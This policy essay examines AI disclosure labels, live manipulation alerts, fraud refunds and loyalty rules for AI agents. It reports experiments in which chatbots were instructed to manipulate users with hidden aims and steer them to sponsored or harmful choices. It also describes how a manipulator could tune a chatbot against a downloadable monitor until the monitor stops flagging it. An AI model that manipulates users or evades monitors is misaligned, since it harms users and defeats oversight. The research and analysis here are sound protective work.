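Lawmakers sometimes require disclosure for reasons other than changing behaviour. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the labelling code by saying that Europeans have "a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *European Commission published the final Code of Practice* (2026) reproduces her statement. On this view, a company owes people the truth about who or what is talking to them, even if they would make the same choice without it. For example, someone may object to discussing a bereavement with a machine, however good its advice is.

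A label meant to respect users should be judged by whether they end up knowing what it discloses. By that standard, the AI label on policy messages succeeded, because nearly everyone who saw it believed that an AI was the author. Researchers who call such a label a failure because opinions still shifted are right only if the label was meant to prevent that. Virkkunen blurs this distinction by adding that transparency protects trust, which is a claim about effects and needs evidence.

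Disclosure can also make a company easier to hold to account. Under SB 1119, operators that admit children must publish a child safety policy, and most large ones will have to pay for independent audits and publish summaries of the results. New York's law on advanced models goes further by letting the attorney general seek penalties from a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. That enforcement may benefit even users who never read the framework.

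Platforms can use machine-readable marks to find AI images automatically, which helps with enforcement, and researchers can use them to estimate how much AI content is in circulation. Most readers will never see the marks, so the marks can't warn them directly.

Some required data will be less informative. From July 2027, Californian operators must report how many times they have referred users to a crisis service, and the state will publish the figures. A rising count could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved, or that more people use the chatbot, and it can't show whether the referrals helped.

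A missing label is also easy to prove. An inspector can start a conversation with the chatbot and see whether the notice appears. Proving manipulation under Article 5 is harder because the inspector would have to show that the system distorted people's decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. A clear labeling duty is therefore easier to enforce, but it may tempt regulators to pursue missing notices instead of harmful designs.

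### The dispute over false reassurance

Supporters of labels can argue that they are cheap, leave adults free to choose, and tell people something true. A label that protects only one user in fifty may still be worthwhile if it costs almost nothing to display. Labels also don't seem to have stopped lawmakers from going further. California and New York both passed stronger rules within a year of their first notice requirements taking effect. But the stronger rules mainly protect children, and most adults in both states still have only the notices.

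Critics fear that labels create a false sense of safety, for example because people who see one assume that someone has dealt with the problem. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, a privacy seal cancelled the benefit of a privacy warning, and in another, an AI label made false health posts look more credible. But warnings about flattery and party bias slightly reduced people's trust in chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning may lead people to rely on a chatbot more, but this has not been tested.

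Another version concerns unlabeled content. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 videos in a feed are AI-made. Of these, 150 come from honest creators who label them as the law requires, and 50 come from people who want to deceive and leave the label off.

| | Any video, before the law | Unlabelled video, after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is AI-made | 20% | 5.9% |
| Chance that it is an AI-made deception | 5% | 5.9% |

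Because honest AI videos are now labelled, the remaining unlabelled videos are much less likely to be AI-made but slightly more likely to be deceptive. Viewers who conclude that an unlabelled video is probably real are right 94% of the time, but they are in more danger than before if they used to check every surprising video and now check only the labelled ones. The labels do no harm to viewers who stay as careful as they were. The main label experiments didn't examine how many people become less careful in this way.

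The remaining objection is that a label moves the blame from the company to the user. Some British banks used fraud warnings this way, and an AI company might similarly argue that a user who followed bad advice had been told it came from a machine. California's SB 243 and SB 1119 partly address this by stating that their duties add to those under other laws, so displaying the notice doesn't excuse a company from its other obligations. The spread of notices hasn't prevented lawsuits under general consumer law either. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

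A notice with no legal effect might still discourage people from complaining, as fine print did in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers' experiments. A user who remembers clicking past "AI can make mistakes" may feel they have no right to object.

New York's new law voids any contract term that shifts an operator's liability to users in exchange for access to the service. But this provision applies only to violations of that law, which protects minors, so an adult who loses money on a flattering chatbot's advice has to rely on other laws to challenge such a term.

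## What protects people where a warning does not?

A label or notice leaves the user to work out what might go wrong and what to do about it. Other protections leave less to the user. A live alert points to the suspicious message, and a delay or a second opinion helps people respond to it. Refund rules and limits on what the stronger side can do can protect even people who never notice anything wrong.

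### Alerts during a conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that flags manipulation during a chatbot conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warns that it could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in that reply: emotional, cognitive or social. After that, a small tag appears under every manipulative reply. Clicking a tag highlights the manipulative phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may be affecting the user and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary laid out like a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far.

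The 488 American participants asked for advice from a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions about money. Before and after the conversation, they rated how true a related statement was from 0 to 100. Ratings moved 15.3 points in the intended direction among people using an ordinary chat window and 3.3 points among those using the DISARM interface, a reduction of 78%. The low end of the plausible range for that reduction is about half.

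But DISARM didn't have to detect the chatbot's tactics or hidden aims. The researchers made the chatbot choose both before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed those choices. A real detector would have only the conversation to go on. When Smith and colleagues had a language model label 100 replies from the text alone, it agreed with two human readers little more often than chance would predict. The readers agreed only moderately with each other, so it isn't clear what a detector should flag.

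The 78% therefore shows what alerts might do with nearly perfect information. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show what people do when an alert appears on honest advice. The comparison group got no warning, so the opening notice alone might explain much of the benefit. Orchinik and Rand roughly halved persuasion with a few sentences. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when someone resisted, which a determined persuader would not do.

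In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. Its 28 replies included ten scripted attempts to steer them, such as flattery or lavish praise for one hotel. A separate AI model checked each reply, reading only the text. There were five groups of 30 people. In two of them, when the model found something suspicious, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user to reconsider.

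| Group | Followed the chatbot's steering | Share of steering replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Read about the tactics beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Read about them and wrote an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Live alert that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Live alert that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss made a significant difference. In a choice between two real hotels, the chatbot praised the one with the lower rating and the higher price. Half of the unprotected group chose that hotel, compared with 13% of the people who got the dismissible alert. The compulsory written answer, which the researchers had expected to work best, produced no clear benefit.

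The experiment doesn't show that alerts work better than advance teaching. The differences between the four protected groups were not significant, and with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the teaching. The measure of compliance is also crude, because it counts accepting a sensible suggestion as a failure if the chatbot used flattery when making it.

People who got the dismissible alert resisted more, but they didn't flag more messages or report more awareness of manipulation. They may have seen no need to flag a message that the alert had already pointed out. A study that measured only awareness would have missed the benefit.

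False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. In the dismissable-alert group, the detector caught about 8.7 of the ten scripted attempts at manipulation and raised about four alarms on the other 18 replies, so nearly a third of its alarms were false. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative, the same detector would raise about 26 false alarms for every attempt it caught. Users would probably learn to dismiss them, as bank customers learn to tap through fraud warnings.

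A monitor also has to read private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model that anyone can download, so that a later version might run on the user's own device. Someone building a manipulative chatbot could also download the model and practise against it until it no longer flagged the manipulation.

### Time to think and someone to ask

An alert works only if the user can respond to it while the counterparty is still talking. A cooling-off period lets people reconsider after the conversation ends. In the European Union, for example, consumers can cancel most online and doorstep purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Sah and colleagues' experiments on conflicted advice support the idea, since people felt less pressure to follow an adviser when they could change their minds later.

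A right to cancel is little use against a scammer who has vanished with the money. It also doesn't help buyers who don't discover the problem in time, and many won't discover a harsh clause until they need to rely on the contract. Honest sellers have to handle returned goods and may raise prices to cover the cost.

Delaying a payment can work against scammers too. The OECD's *Protecting Consumers from Financial Scams and Frauds*, a survey of national policies, describes guidance that Hong Kong's banking regulator issued in 2024. The guidance says banks should alert customers to high-risk payments and, if a customer insists on going ahead, can consider halting the payment temporarily or involving the police.

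A pause protects people best when haste is the problem. It could have helped Oliver, who paid a fake tax official partly to get him off the phone before a meeting. It would probably have done little for Mr Lee, whose online girlfriend had weeks to answer every doubt. Mr A's bank held both of his payments, but the scammer used the time to coach him. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, some of whom may be paying the deposit on a house. If one in 20 held payments is fraudulent, the bank delays 19 genuine payments for each fraudulent one.

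People can also restrict themselves in advance. The OECD reports that Canada plans to require banks to let customers set their own transfer limits and switch off high-risk account features. A customer who sets a limit before any scammer calls is like the judge who commits to a stricter standard before the prosecutor designs his investigation. A scammer could still talk the customer into raising the limit, so any increase should take effect only after a delay.

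Calling a trusted person adds a second judgement. Suppose a customer and a friend each miss 40% of scams and wrongly reject 10% of honest offers. If either can stop a payment and their mistakes are independent, 16% of scams get past both of them, but together they reject 19% of honest offers. Their mistakes won't be independent if the friend hears only the scammer's story, retold by someone who believes it. The friend would do better to ring the bank or look up the company without the customer's help.

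Scammers work hard to keep victims from talking to anyone, which suggests that outsiders can disrupt scams. A shop assistant stopped Daniel from buying a second batch of gift cards. But a relative with a veto over an adult's spending can abuse it, and most people would resent having that veto imposed on them. Letting customers choose who holds the veto, and replace that person later, answers part of this objection.

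### An AI agent on the user's side

An AI agent can read a whole contract, compare dozens of sellers and turn down an adviser without feeling awkward. Its user then only has to decide whether to trust the agent and what limits to give it, instead of judging each offer.

An agent weaker than its opponent will tend to get worse prices, as the smaller model did in Project Deal. The smaller model's users might still have done better than if they had bargained for themselves, but the project didn't test that.

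Turning down a bad deal usually takes less skill than negotiating a good one. Ordinary software could have rejected the loss-making contracts that Liang and Xu's weakest agents signed. A weaker agent therefore protects its user better when it has a price cap and a list of unacceptable terms, neither of which it can waive.

Such limits can't supply missing facts. A price cap won't reveal that a car's gearbox is worn, and an agent facing Samuelson and Bazerman's oil company would lose money on average at any price it offered. Agents can also be manipulated. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which AI agents followed manipulative designs on test websites.

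An agent that serves someone else's interest can do more harm than a weak agent, because its user has stopped checking. Salvi and colleagues' promotional chatbot got most of its users to take a sponsored book, and DISARM's chatbot misled the person it was supposed to be advising.

Users could avoid one conflict of interest by paying the agent's developer directly, so that the developer doesn't depend on commissions from sellers. People who can't afford a subscription might then be left with sponsored agents. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend a monitor independent of the chatbot's provider. That could help here as well, but somebody would have to pay for it too.

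### Making banks pay for fraud

Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment fraud, normally within five business days. This protects people even if they believed the scammer completely. The limit is £85,000 per claim. The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime* reports that it was cut from £415,000 after the industry objected. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, and it splits the cost of the refund equally with the bank that received the money.

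The rule gives banks a reason to stop fraud themselves. Suppose a £2,000 payment has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, which makes the average loss £20. If the customer bears the loss, neither bank saves anything by checking the payment. If the banks split it equally, each can save up to £10. The split weakens each bank's incentive, because neither would pay £12 for a check that prevented the fraud, even though it would save them £20 in total. But it gives receiving banks, which had rarely paid for refunds before, a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money.

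Customers have to meet a standard of caution, which requires them to pay attention to relevant warnings, report the scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to a police report if the bank asks for one. A bank can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) reports that victims got back 88% of the money in eligible claims during the rule's first 18 months. But nearly a third of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rule, which doesn't cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or most payments between a customer's own accounts. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, included many of these losses and found that the share refunded rose from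 54% to 65%. The share varied from 21% to 94% between firms, partly because they record claims differently.

It is harder to tell whether the rule reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, points to rising losses, and Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the association's newest figures.

| Source | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics | Scams that took place in the rule's first year, compared with 2023 | Losses down 21%, or £73 million a year |
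| UK Finance | Claims that banks closed in 2025, compared with 2024 | Losses up 19% |
| Business Quarter | Claims in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier | Losses up 22%, cases up 25% |

The first two results are compatible. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment fraud may take a year or more to report it, so many of the 2025 claims concerned older scams. UK Finance also includes international payments and larger businesses. Frontier counted only scams reported within six months, which leaves out much of the investment fraud.

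The figures for 2026 are harder to explain this way. Purchase scams made up about 69% of the cases, and a buyer usually notices fairly soon that a parcel hasn't come. Frontier had already seen the number of scam payments rise again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in small sums. The early benefit may be fading, or fraud may be growing for other reasons.

The rule took effect at every bank at once, so Frontier had no comparison group and relied partly on the fact that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. This is some evidence that the rule worked, although unusually high rates tend to fall somewhat without any new policy.

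Some fraud also seems to have moved to international transfers, where losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier estimates that the rule costs firms £44–56 million a year in prevention and administration, which is less than the £73 million fall in fraud. If the rule also prevented £18 million of scams that victims hadn't yet reported, but caused the whole £39 million rise in international fraud, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. Frontier still expects the benefits to be larger than the costs, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

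Critics of refunds worry that customers will become careless. Frontier found no evidence of this. Banks rarely reject claims for lack of caution, but that is weak evidence that customers are careful, because banks told Frontier that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. One firm used it in more than a quarter of cases, and others never did. Only 24% of consumers had heard of the rule in January 2025, so most had no reason to change their behaviour. Carelessness could still become a problem as more people learn about refunds.

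Stricter checks have also made some genuine payments harder, mainly those that look risky, such as transfers abroad. Use of the main payment system has kept growing, so the checks don't seem to have driven many customers away, but nobody has counted the genuine payments they stopped.

Banks object that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. Business Quarter reports that 58% of cases began on online platforms and 16% through telecommunications networks, and UK Finance wants both industries to do more. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges the rule has improved outcomes for victims but argues refunds are not stopping fraud. Making platforms share the cost would give them an incentive like the one receiving banks now have. The PSR plans a consultation in December 2026 that will include guidance on the standard of caution and new data on the platforms fraudsters use (*APP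 scams policy roadmap*, 2026). Decisions are due in May 2027.

A similar refund rule for bad advice from an AI would be harder to write. A bank transfer leaves a record of the sum and the recipient, but someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may have been manipulated or just unlucky.

### Unfair terms and loyal advisers

Unfair-terms law protects buyers even if they never read the contract. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and duties to the consumer's disadvantage. Courts generally can't use this test to review the price or the main subject of the contract if those terms are plainly worded. They can therefore strike out a hidden penalty, but they usually can't help someone who agreed to pay too much.

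Banning harsh terms can leave both sides better off if fair terms are worth more to buyers than they cost the seller. In the earlier example of a program, fair terms were worth an extra $15 to buyers and cost the seller $10 a copy. But if fair terms cost $20 a copy, a ban would make buyers pay about $20 for something worth $15 to them.

The law therefore needs courts or regulators who can tell which protections are worth their cost. Opponents call this paternalistic, because some buyers would rather have the cheaper product. That objection is good when buyers have compared the terms and chosen the harsher ones, but much weaker for software licences, which hardly anyone opens.

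Furth-Matzkin and Sommers' experiments suggest that customers who find a charge in the fine print don't dispute it, so a term can also do harm after the law has made it void. A regulator that makes companies delete an unfair term will therefore protect more people than a court that refuses to enforce it for the few who sue.

Duties of loyalty require advisers to put the client's interests first. American investment advisers owe such a duty, but they can keep many conflicts of interest if they disclose them fully and the client consents, which brings back the problems of disclosure. Britain went further at the end of 2012 and banned commissions on most new investment advice to ordinary customers.

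A ban on commissions removes a reason for advisers to exaggerate, so clients no longer have to guess how far to discount advice because of commissions. But clients then have to pay for advice directly, and people with small savings may decide to do without it.

Regulators could test an AI agent's loyalty more easily than a human adviser's by giving it the same request thousands of times while randomly changing which products are sponsored. If a fifth of the products are sponsored, a loyal agent should recommend them about a fifth of the time. Salvi and colleagues' experiment worked similarly, and their promotional chatbot would have failed the test badly.

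### Changing how the AI behaves

The developer of an AI model can also stop it from manipulating people. New York and California have started to require this for children by restricting flattery. For adults, developers could limit how much and how fast the AI writes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that such limits made their AI only as persuasive as coached debaters. Coached debaters are still very persuasive, though, and the same limits would make a chatbot worse at explaining a tax form.

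Smith and colleagues argue that an AI should change course when a user asks for the other side, refuses a suggestion or tells it to stop. It could drop its hidden aim, present competing views, admit uncertainty or hand the conversation to an agent without the same incentive. They also suggest using the AI's plan to block a manipulative reply before the user sees it, but they tested none of these ideas.

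Their experiment shows why the developer is in a better position than an outside monitor. DISARM worked because it had access to the chatbot's plan, which a developer may be able to read but a user can't. But manipulation often comes from training rather than an explicit instruction, as Smith and colleagues point out, and then there may be no plan to read. A developer that profits from the manipulation also has little reason to look for one, so regulators or independent testers would have to check how the system behaves.

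Strict limits would block some useful persuasion as well. ChatGPT talked many of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants out of mistaken economic beliefs, which a model that avoided every disagreement would not have done. A rule against hidden aims and false claims would do less damage than a rule against persuasion, though it is harder to enforce than a word limit. None of these rules would stop a criminal who runs a downloaded model with the safeguards removed, so banks would still need to watch the accounts that receive victims' money.
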